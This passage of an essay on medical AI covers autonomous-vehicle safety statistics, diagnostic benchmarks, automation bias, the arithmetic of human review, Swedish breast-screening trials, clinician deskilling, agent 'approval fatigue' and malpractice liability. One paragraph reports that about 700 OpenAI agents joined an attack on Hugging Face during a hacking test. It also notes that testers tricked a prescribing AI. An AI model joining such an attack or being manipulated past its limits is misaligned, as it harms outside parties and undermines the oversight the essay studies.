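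Neither study covers enough miles to show how often the cars kill people. Kalra and Paddock (2016) of the RAND Corporation calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with confidence that its death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. By the rule of three again, a fleet with no deaths in 56.7 million miles could still have a true rate of about 5 per 100 million.

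After Uber's test car killed Elaine Herzberg, prosecutors charged its driver. A Waymo taxi has no driver, so an injured pedestrian will probably seek compensation from Waymo, which built the driving system and runs the fleet. Waymo pays for many of its own mistakes, and when it finds one, it can change the software in every car. But a hospital that licenses X-ray software from another firm may have to pay for errors in the software that it cannot fix.

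### Beating doctors on test cases

Supporters of unsupervised medical AI also cite tests in which AI outperforms physicians. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft created a diagnostic exercise from 304 difficult cases in the New England Journal of Medicine. The AI or the doctor read a short description of the case, then asked questions and ordered tests before naming the disease. Microsoft's system diagnosed 80% of cases correctly in its standard version and about 85% in its most accurate version. Twenty-one experienced physicians averaged 20%.

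The physicians worked without colleagues, reference books or internet searches, all of which they would use for a baffling case. Every patient in the exercise also had something unusual, whereas a family doctor spends much of her day with people who will get better on their own. A system that is good at rare diseases might frighten many of them with needless tests, which the exercise could not measure.

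Doctronic ran a comparison closer to everyday medicine, checking its AI's conclusions against the clinician's in 500 urgent-care video visits. The main diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Where the diagnoses differed, expert reviewers preferred the AI's in 36.1% of cases. Oskowitz has called the system "infinitely safer than a human doctor", but the study falls far short of supporting that claim. Four of the 500 treatment plans did not match, and the study did not measure how the patients fared. It also tested urgent care, while the Utah pilot renews drugs for chronic conditions.

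Another difficulty is that test cases usually come with the relevant facts already written down. In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. When given the descriptions directly, the AI models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people who used any method they liked. Those consulting the models left out details or failed to pick the right suggestion from several.

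Those models are now old, and newer ones may ask better questions. Doctronic also asks its patients a fixed set of questions, which should help. But the study shows why a developer needs results from the clinic as well as from an exam. The eye-screening trial had ordinary staff take real photographs, but most comparisons with physicians don't include a step like that.

### From one narrow task to many

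The successes so far come from clearly defined tasks, and Doctorow could fairly say that automating them saves only a small part of a professional's work. Companies plan to move beyond them. Doctronic's other founder, Matt Pavelle, hopes to add injected drugs for diabetes and weight loss once the system has proved safe. Oskowitz imagines doctors each managing thousands more patients while AI orders tests and interprets the results. Mello warns of "scope creep", in which a product that passed one careful review gains new powers with less scrutiny. The eye-screening trial is no evidence that the same company's software could read an X-ray, and a clean record with hay fever tablets is little evidence that a system would be safe with insulin.

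Utah's officials accept part of this. They are less willing to test a use if an error would do great harm or be hard to undo, and they demand more evidence as the risk rises. This is close to Doctorow's rule, except that they think the limit on acceptable uses can change. In October the state announced agreements with the other two companies Holland & Knight gives as examples: August AI, which renews prescriptions, and Expect Fitness, which plans exercises for women with pelvic floor problems. Stevens (2026) reported in *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* that the state would also use outside evaluators.

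Growth also spreads any fault in the software. If Doctronic's AI fails to ask about kidney disease, it does so for every patient on that drug, in every state that lets it prescribe. Reviews in phase three may be slow to reveal such a fault. Suppose the software handles 10,000 renewals a month and ten are dangerous. A reviewer who reads a random 5% and recognises every error has a 60% chance of seeing none of the ten. If she reads 10%, the chance is still 35%. The state could improve the odds by having more renewals of blood thinners checked and fewer of vitamins.

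Hospitals also worry that AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, may do something nobody authorised. In July 2026 about 700 OpenAI agents joined an attack on the software company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, as METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Doctronic's software has a much smaller job, but testers hired to attack it found possible weaknesses that appear when a user deliberately tries to trick it. The state thinks these pose little risk to ordinary patients, and it has blocked controlled drugs outright.

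A firm block of this kind protects patients better than telling the AI to follow the rules, because the pharmacy's computer would reject any AI renewal for a drug that isn't on the list, whether the AI had made a mistake or a patient had fooled it. Trading firms limit automated orders in a similar way. But the pharmacy's computer can't detect that a patient taking a listed drug has started bleeding, so the most dangerous wrong renewals may be ones that stay within every limit.

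## Whether reviewers catch the errors

A fixed limit can't stop software from renewing a permitted drug for a patient who has started to bleed, but a doctor who reads the request might. She might also refuse a renewal that the patient needed. Her review makes patients safer only if she prevents more harm than she causes, which depends on how accurate the AI is and how carefully she works.

### When review reduces errors

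Let *e* be the AI's error rate, *d* the reviewer's catch rate (the share of the AI's errors that she notices and corrects) and *f* her wrongful override rate (the share of the AI's correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones). The error rate after review is

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Here *e*(1 − *d*) counts the AI's errors that she lets through, and (1 − *e*)*f* counts the new errors that she makes. Review therefore reduces errors only if

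*e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*

The figures below are invented to illustrate the formula.

| Per 10,000 cases | Weaker AI | Better AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI error rate (*e*) | 2% | 0.5% |
| Catch rate (*d*) | 60% | 30% |
| Wrongful override rate (*f*) | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Errors by the AI | 200 | 50 |
| Errors the reviewer catches | 120 | 15 |
| New errors the reviewer makes | 49 | 50 |
| Errors after review | 129 | 85 |

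The reviewer removes about a third of the weaker AI's errors. With the better AI, she introduces more errors than she catches, so its output would contain fewer errors if nobody reviewed it. To break even, she would have to catch 99.5% of its errors or cut her wrongful override rate to about 0.15%.

This treats all errors as equally bad. Suppose instead that the better AI's 50 errors are all missed tumours, of which the reviewer catches 15, and that her 50 new errors all send healthy patients for a needless CT scan. Her review is then worthwhile if a missed tumour is more than 3.3 times as bad as a needless scan (50 divided by 15), and most people would agree that it is. In general, if the errors she catches are *w* times as harmful as the ones she makes, review helps when *w* × *e* × *d* > (1 − *e*) × *f*.

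But a reviewer can also make the more dangerous kind of error, which is to dismiss a real tumour. Suppose 100 films show a tumour, and the AI marks 90 of them. If the reviewer finds three of the ten it missed but dismisses nine of its correct marks as harmless shadows, six more patients have an unreported tumour than if she had left the AI's results unchanged.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

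The table gives the better AI a lower catch rate because reviewers probably catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rarer. The best evidence comes from experiments on visual search by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues. People who searched images for a target missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One explanation is that people who rarely find anything give up sooner. *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance* notes that many of their misses happen because they never look at the target.

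Radiologists have the same problem. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half of the images showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary work than in the session.

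Of every 1,000 women screened in North America, three or four are likely to have breast cancer (*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*). An AI that is wrong in 0.5% of cases makes errors about as rarely. If the AI has already picked out most of the tumours, those left among the films it calls normal are even rarer. The people in Wolfe's experiments were looking for targets, not an AI's mistakes, so applying the results to reviewers is an inference. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, reports a task in which even novices did not miss more of the targets when they were rare, possibly because the task was easy.

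Reviewers' attention also fades. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people to watch for failures, but even a motivated person can't keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if little happens on it. She added that operators lose the practice they need to take over when the machine fails. Fading attention may affect a radiologist less than a safety driver, because an X-ray stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on, while a road hazard may be visible for only seconds.

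A reviewer may also have good reason to defer to the AI. Suppose the AI is wrong on 0.5% of films, a radiologist working alone is wrong on 5%, and their errors are unrelated. If both must call each film normal or abnormal, the AI will be right in about ten out of every eleven disagreements. If the radiologist knows this and always defers, she will make fewer errors than if she trusted herself, but she will never correct the AI. To be useful as a reviewer, she has to recognise the disagreements in which the AI is wrong.

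### Following wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several experiments on automation bias. In one of them, Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a rating of how suspicious it looked. The radiologists thought a new AI product had supplied the ratings, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

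| Radiologists | Correct when the advice was right | Correct when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column is the catch rate. The middle column implies a wrongful override rate of 18% to 20%, far above the 0.5% in the invented example. With these rates and an AI that is wrong in 30% of cases, the formula gives an error rate after review of about 29% for the very experienced radiologists and 38% for the inexperienced ones, who would have made fewer errors by accepting every rating.

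These figures probably exaggerate both problems. The ratings were on a scale, so some of the wrongful overrides may have been small disagreements about how suspicious an image looked. The invented AI was also wrong far more often than real products are, and nobody's treatment depended on the answers. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about as much when researchers said it came from a human expert, so the effect isn't specific to AI.

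A radiologist can question a wrong mark, but when the AI misses a tumour, nothing on the screen prompts her to look again. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez reviews, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI. For the cancers that the AI had missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The earlier example of a radiologist who compares her reading with the AI's assumed that her misses are unrelated to the AI's. This study casts doubt on that assumption, though it was small and used an unusually high share of AI errors.

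Some systems give no output when they fail, so reviewers have nothing to check. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it had missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who get seven false alarms for every real one may stop taking the alerts seriously.

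Chatbots write fluently, which can make a wrong answer more convincing. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The researchers gave 44 physicians 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its answers critically. Half could consult ChatGPT-4o's normal recommendations, and the other half could consult recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Physicians offered the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

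If the whole difference came from the three altered cases, these physicians still chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of them, a much better catch rate than in the mammogram experiment. But the physicians were free to ignore the chatbot, and only about 70% consulted it (NEJM Clinician). The errors were also common. Because every physician had taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped.

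Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, found that doctors resist wrong AI advice better than the public does. They asked 623 members of the public to tell harmless moles from melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, in photographs. When the AI explained its answer in words, a correct answer raised their accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, but a wrong one lowered it by 21.1. Without an explanation, a correct answer raised accuracy by 8.6 points and a wrong one lowered it by 14.6. The explanations seem to have made people trust the AI more, although they are supposed to help people spot its errors.

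Xu and colleagues also asked 153 primary care physicians to name skin diseases from photographs. Correct AI advice helped them a great deal, and wrong advice hardly changed their accuracy. However, they got only 11.5% of the diagnoses right without AI, so they had little accuracy to lose. A physician who replaces the AI's wrong answer with another wrong answer also hasn't caught the error. Medical students who did the same task were more likely to be right only when the AI was right, which is stronger evidence that expertise protects people.

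### Whether people and AI do better together

A reviewer who catches some errors may still add nothing overall. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from "synergy", in which a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone looked for synergy in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in Nature Human Behaviour. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in tasks that involved making a decision. Working together tended to improve on the better of the two when that was the person, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This fits the arithmetic above, because a person who is less accurate than the AI will often be wrong when she overrides it.

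Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 American physicians to diagnose difficult written cases using their usual resources, with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians had access to better answers than their own but mostly didn't benefit. The trial did not measure why, but they may have prompted GPT-4 badly or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

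Later work is more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved how physicians handled patient-care tasks, and work suggesting larger benefits when physicians are trained in AI or work with the software in a planned way. The result of Goh's trial may therefore reflect the effect of giving doctors a chatbot without much guidance more than what a well-designed team could do.

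AI can also help doctors with real patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomised trial with 15,965 hospital patients. An AI analysed their electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and warned the responsible physician when it predicted a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the group with AI warnings had died, compared with 4.3% in the group without them, or about seven fewer deaths per 1,000 patients. This benefit depended on physicians acting on correct warnings, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would have corrected wrong ones.

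### Breast screening in Sweden

The largest randomised trial of radiologists working with AI is MASAI, in Sweden's breast-screening programme. Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI. The AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*).

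About 90% of the mammograms in the AI group needed only one radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This reduces the readings per 100 women from 200 to about 110, which closely matches the reported 44% fall in workload.

| | Reading with AI | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
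| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, include the tumours that screening missed. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if its rate was no more than 20% higher, so it passed, but the trial doesn't prove that it prevents interval cancers. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75, compared with 89).

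For every 1,000 women screened, screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers, but there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening. Others may have grown so slowly that they would never have harmed the woman, in which case finding them led to needless treatment. The trial did not measure how often this happened or whether fewer women died of breast cancer. It also tested only one AI system in one country.

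Large programmes elsewhere also found more cancers with AI. In Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 screenings while false alarms fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without. Neither assigned women at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gain.

MASAI is good evidence that one radiologist with AI can safely replace two radiologists for most mammograms. It is weaker evidence that radiologists catch the AI's errors, because no group in the trial relied on the AI alone. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, comes closer to testing this. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while AI alone found 2% fewer. The plausible ranges for these figures overlap, so the radiologist's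 contribution is uncertain. The radiologist also read the mammograms without seeing the AI's result, and a consensus meeting considered the examinations that the AI flagged (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*), so even the AI-only reading wasn't fully automated.

MASAI's allocation of radiologists may have helped. In Norwegian data, the version of the software that MASAI used gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found. If the same was true in Sweden, about one in 18 of the mammograms that two radiologists read showed cancer, compared with about one in 1,100 of those that one radiologist read. The hospital assigned the second radiologist to mammograms where cancer was more common. But the radiologist reading alone had to find cancers that were much rarer than in ordinary screening, and Wolfe's experiments suggest that people do worst when what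 they are looking for is rare.

### Loss of skill

A reviewer who works with AI every day may become worse at doing the job without it. In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark possible adenomas on the live picture so the doctor can quickly look at them again. In a trial with 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, doctors using the software found an adenoma in 54.8% of patients, compared with 40.4% without it.

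In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, either in the three months before the centres introduced AI or in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. If the introduction of AI caused this drop, the doctors missed adenomas in 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without it.

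The study doesn't prove that. Nobody randomly assigned the patients or the doctors, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI after it was introduced may have had fewer adenomas to find. The time of year may also have affected the results. Even if the effect is real, three months is too short to show whether it lasts or whether a few weeks without AI would undo it.

If reviewers lost skill, they would catch fewer errors over time, so a hospital couldn't assume that the catch rate it measured for its radiologists in the first month would last. Sánchez proposes regularly testing how well clinicians work without AI and recording how often they disagree with it, although a radiologist who never disagrees may either have excellent software or have stopped checking its results.

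### Designing a better review

Doctorow proposes that the radiologist read each film before she sees the AI's answer. This keeps the AI from influencing her first opinion, though she may still abandon that opinion afterwards. Xu and colleagues randomly varied the order and found no difference in final accuracy for the public or for physicians. However, when physicians saw the AI's answer and its written explanation first, the share who were right only when the AI was right rose by 19 percentage points. The physicians who saw the advice first also got a second look with the advice hidden, which a busy hospital probably wouldn't arrange. Judging first is therefore a reasonable precaution, but it saves the radiologist no reading time, and the evidence that it reduces errors is limited.

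A hospital could also plant cases with known errors among the real ones, to keep reviewers alert. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets. The only one that worked was showing occasional bursts of frequent targets, with feedback on the answers, but this also raised the number of false alarms (*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*). *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planting cases did not lead to more cancers being detected than having two people screen each image. In January 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* still described the problem of missing rare targets as "particularly stubborn".

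Planted errors are more useful than real ones for measuring the share of errors that reviewers catch, because hospitals discover many real errors late or never. If a hospital plants 100 errors and its radiologists catch 60, their true catch rate is probably between 50% and 70%. The planted errors have to be as hard to spot as real ones, and staff have to make sure that no report with a planted error reaches a patient's record.

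Sending reviewers only the doubtful cases makes errors more common in the cases they see. The better AI from the invented example makes 50 errors in 10,000 cases. Suppose the 1,000 cases with its lowest confidence scores contain 40 of those errors. Errors then make up 4% of what the reviewer sees. If her catch rate rises to 60% as a result, she catches 24 of them and introduces about five new errors.

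| Better AI, per 10,000 cases | Errors |
|---|---|
| No review | 50 |
| Review of every case, 30% catch rate | 85 |
| Review of 1,000 doubtful cases, 60% catch rate | 31 |

The reviewer does a tenth of the work and the result is much safer, but nobody can catch the ten errors among the other 9,000 cases. If the AI is often confidently wrong, few of its errors will be among the doubtful cases the reviewer sees, and the advantage disappears.

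Other AI models can help reviewers decide which cases deserve attention. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial with 72 physicians who could consult ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured warning light based on ratings by three models from different families. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, but the trial doesn't show whether the accuracy figure or the warning light made the difference. The researchers also inserted the errors themselves, so the other models were not especially likely to make the same ones. The light may fail to warn physicians when several models make the same mistake on their own.

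Employers can also limit how many cases a reviewer gets. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to focus on borderline marks or the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark wrongly. The workshops didn't measure how many errors participants caught. More time doesn't guarantee a better search, because a radiologist with enough time to search the whole film may still stop early. Making people respond more slowly was one of the six remedies that failed when Wolfe and colleagues tried them.

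### When an agent takes many steps

In most of these experiments, a person accepts or rejects a single answer. But an AI agent may take dozens of steps, such as searching records, editing files and sending messages, to carry out one request. Suppose a task has 50 steps and the agent gets each one wrong 1% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one step is wrong is about 39%. If a person reviews every step and catches 60% of the errors, the chance that an error gets through falls to 18%. If approval becomes routine and she catches only 10%, it is 36%, hardly better than no review. If she also wrongly blocks 0.5% of the correct steps, she will interrupt about one task in five unnecessarily.

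Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that current agents make careless approval likely. The agent keeps asking for permission, and the user, who wants the task finished, gets used to granting it. They call this "approval fatigue". The agent also produces plans, explanations and results faster than anyone can read them. Experienced programmers cope by taking shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan or that code is correct if it passes its automatic tests. The argument draws partly on users' own accounts and early studies, and nobody has yet measured how often people catch agents' errors with the care that Dratsch and colleagues took for mammograms.

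A reviewer who approves each step separately can also miss an error that comes from combining steps. A hospital might allow an agent to read patient records and to send emails. Each step looks normal, but together they could send one patient's results to another. If the agent opens a record at step 3 and sends the email at step 40, the reviewer needs to remember whose record it was to notice the error.

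One remedy is to ask for approval less often, and only before steps that are hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion. A reviewer with ten minutes for a task has 12 seconds for each of 50 requests, but more than three minutes for each of three. Mitchell and colleagues recommend pauses at important points and displays that help the reviewer work out what the agent has done. They also want employers to rotate reviewers and help them keep up their skills. But later steps can look correct because they are consistent with an early mistake. If the agent opened the record of another patient with the same name, the final prescription may suit that record. The reviewer needs to see the patient's date of birth beside the prescription, not only the agent's summary.

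Careless approvals may also affect later versions of the agent. Companies commonly train their models on people's feedback, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that poor oversight could therefore reinforce itself. If tired users approve bad steps, and a company treats those approvals as signs of good work, it may train the next version to repeat the mistakes.

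## Who pays under present law

When nobody catches an error, the injured person has to find somebody whom the law obliges to pay. Suppose a 50-year-old man arrives at an emergency department with slurred speech and a weak arm. He may be having a stroke, in which either a clot blocks a blood vessel in the brain or a vessel bursts. A drug called t-PA dissolves clots but makes bleeding worse, so the doctors order a CT scan before deciding whether to use it. AI software analyses the scan, a radiologist reports no bleeding, and the doctors give him the drug. But his brain was bleeding, and he suffers permanent damage.

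He can sue the radiologist, the hospital and the software's developer. His chances depend partly on whether the AI flagged the bleed. If it did, he has no obvious complaint about the software, but the radiologist will have to explain why she dismissed a correct warning. If it didn't, he may have a claim against the developer, but the radiologist can argue that the bleed was hard to see.

### The claim against the radiologist

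The patient has to prove that the radiologist owed him a duty of care, that she breached it, and that the breach caused his injury. Her duty is rarely in doubt, so the argument is mostly about breach and causation.

A competent radiologist may miss a faint bleed, so missing one is not in itself a breach. Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) that in England a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did as proper, unless that opinion has no logical basis. Berz argues that a doctor does not breach this standard merely by disagreeing with software that is more accurate than the average doctor. In her view, a duty to rely on the software arises only if the hospital has endorsed it and the doctor can understand its results well enough to judge them in context.

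Juries find it hard to tell a careless miss from an understandable one. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who observed that once somebody points out an abnormality, jurors can see it themselves and find it hard to excuse a specialist who did not. AI can now point out the abnormality. According to *Radiologist burnout*, some institutions keep a permanent record of the AI's findings on the images, so the patient's lawyer may be able to show the jury the mark that the radiologist dismissed.

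Causation is fairly easy to prove in this example, because the doctors would not have given t-PA if she had reported the bleed. She is still not liable for the damage the bleed had already done. The claim is much harder to prove if nobody gave the drug and the patient complains only of delay. Suppose prompt surgery saves 40 of every 100 such patients. He has to show that it would more likely than not have saved him, and a 40% chance is not enough. An English court would normally award him nothing, while some American states would compensate him for the lost chance.

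A claim can fail on causation after many years. As Mendheim recounts in *Rhonda Kay Armour v. Southeast Alabama Medical Center*, Armour went to an Alabama emergency room in November 2011 with severe back pain and a numb, weak left leg. Her expert later testified that a hospital physician should have consulted a vascular surgeon, who would have prevented the harm to her leg. In March 2026 the state's supreme court ruled for the hospital because she lacked substantial evidence of causation, according to Maynard Nexsen's *Alabama Supreme Court Appellate Alert* (2026). The case did not involve AI, but a patient who blames software also has to show causation.

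AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* describes an analysis of nearly 400,000 American malpractice cases, in which radiology payments averaged $344,197 between 2010 and 2025. Diagnostic errors were involved in 71.3% of the radiology claims, compared with 27.6% of those in other specialties.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who disagrees with AI

Courts have decided few cases about medical AI, so researchers have tested the public's reactions instead. Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues described two invented lawsuits to more than 1,300 people, who acted as jurors. In one, a radiologist missed a brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest of a patient who later died. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI. The study appeared in NEJM AI in June 2025, and Brown University's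 *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the brain bleed:

| What the jurors learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed the bleed too, and has a known rate of such misses | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | 72.9% |

In the chest case, 78.7% sided with the patient when the AI had found the abnormality. A radiologist who misses something is therefore in a worse position if she used an AI that caught it than if she had used no AI. An AI that also misses it gives her little protection, since the gap between 56% and 50% could easily be chance.

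Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The rate in the table is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls normal that are actually abnormal. Bernstein thinks people assume AI is always right, and sympathise more with a radiologist who contradicts it once they learn that it makes mistakes. This explains leniency towards a radiologist who overruled the AI. It explains the drop from 50% to 33% less well, because in that case the AI had agreed with the radiologist. Those jurors may have reasoned that if software that rarely misses a bleed had missed this one, it must have been hard to see.

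Bernstein and several colleagues then tested whether jurors judge a radiologist differently if she first reads the scan without the AI. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* (Nature Health, March 2026), 282 people acting as jurors read about a case like the one at the start of this section. The AI flagged the bleed, the radiologist reported none, and the patient suffered brain damage after receiving t-PA. When the radiologist had read the scan once, with the AI's result in front of her, 106 of 142 jurors (74.7%) found that she had breached her duty. When she had read it without the AI and then again with it, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did.

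The radiologist who read the scan twice had two chances to see the bleed, and she dismissed the same correct warning. Jurors apparently took the extra reading as a sign of care. But there is only limited evidence that reading a scan before seeing the AI's answer reduces errors, so the practice may protect the radiologist in court more than it protects the patient. AJMC (2026) notes that nobody knows whether the extra reading would help her if the AI had missed the bleed.

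Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians about an ovarian cancer patient who came to harm after chemotherapy. Participants rated how reasonable it was for her doctor to accept or reject the dose an AI had recommended. When the AI recommended the standard dose, all three groups thought it more reasonable to accept it than to reject it. The Americans rated accepting it 5.45 out of 7 and rejecting it 4.74. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were about the same.

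The German physicians' views matter because German judges usually appoint an independent medical expert, whose opinion is often decisive, while American jurors have to choose between experts hired by the two sides. The result was similar in both groups. It makes the doctor's dilemma look less evenly balanced than Medical Protection suggested, because she takes the greatest legal risk when she rejects an AI that recommends ordinary care.

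These experiments can show that a single detail changes how people judge a doctor, but they can't predict how often patients will win. Cheng and Shroff (2025), in *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, note that participants received fewer details than a real jury would. Participants also answered alone, without hearing rival experts or discussing the case with other jurors. In every story, an injured patient sued, so the experiments don't measure how AI changes the number of injuries or lawsuits. If AI helps a radiologist find more bleeds, she may be sued less often even though each miss is harder to defend.

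### Errors that nobody could foresee

A radiologist can see a bleed on a scan, but other tools look for patterns that people cannot recognise. Selbst (2020), in *Negligence and AI's Human Users*, argues that negligence law may fail patients harmed by such tools. The law makes people pay only for harm that they could have prevented by taking more care. If software wrongly predicts from thousands of measurements that a patient is safe to go home, and the doctor cannot tell this prediction from a correct one, more care on her part would not have prevented the harm.

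The effect on compensation can be large. Suppose that doctors working without AI harm 200 of every 10,000 patients by mistake, 160 of them through carelessness. With AI, they harm only 50, none through carelessness. None of those 50 patients can win a negligence claim, whereas 160 could before. Selbst accepts that AI may reduce injuries overall, but he is concerned about patients like these 50.

Courts normally learn over time what counts as careful use of a new technology. Selbst doubts this will happen fast enough with AI, because companies keep their systems secret, the technology changes quickly, and a tool that works in one setting may fail in another. He adds that users have limited attention, that software brings new security flaws into decisions, and that its errors may harm some groups more than others.

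His argument is weaker when the error is of a known type. If the developer has warned hospitals that its software misses small bleeds near the skull, a radiologist can foresee such a miss and look there herself. The argument is also weaker when she can check the software's answer against the image, as with the stroke patient. But even then she may not be able to foresee which scans the software will get wrong.

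A patient who can't prove negligence might bring a product liability claim instead. Selbst is uneasy about a general shift toward product liability, because a professional could escape her own duty of care by "buying a fancier computer" and leaving its maker to pay.

### The claim against the hospital

If the hospital employs the radiologist, it has to pay for her negligence, and it usually has more money than she does. If she works for an outside firm, the hospital may not have to pay. The rule about employees does not cover the software, because an AI is not a legal person and so nobody can be liable as its employer.

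The patient may also argue that the hospital itself was careless. It might have installed the software without testing it on scans from its own machines, or ignored radiologists who complained that the software missed bleeds. He has to show that a reasonable hospital would have acted differently and that this would have prevented his injury. Suppose testing would have shown that the software misses 5% of bleeds. The hospital can answer that it would still have bought the software, since a radiologist was going to read every scan.

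Most of the evidence for such a claim is in the hospital's own records. Stanford HAI's *Who's at Fault when AI Fails in Health Care?* (2024) summarises a talk in which Michelle Mello advised hospitals to monitor their riskiest tools most closely and to record exactly which version of a model they use. If a hospital cannot show which version analysed the scan, it may be unable to defend itself, and the patient may be unable to prove his case. Berz argues that English courts can draw conclusions against a party that fails to keep or disclose information within its control, so that it does not benefit from poor records.

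Mello also said that having a person in the loop may make a claim against the hospital or its staff more likely to succeed, because the error may be connected to how that person used the tool. She thought a bad, opaque model might attract fewer lawsuits than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers would struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the harm.

Mello warned that patients who were not told about the AI could add an informed consent claim to a malpractice claim. This would be of little help to the stroke patient, because he would have to show that he would have refused the scan or the software in an emergency.

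### The claim against the developer

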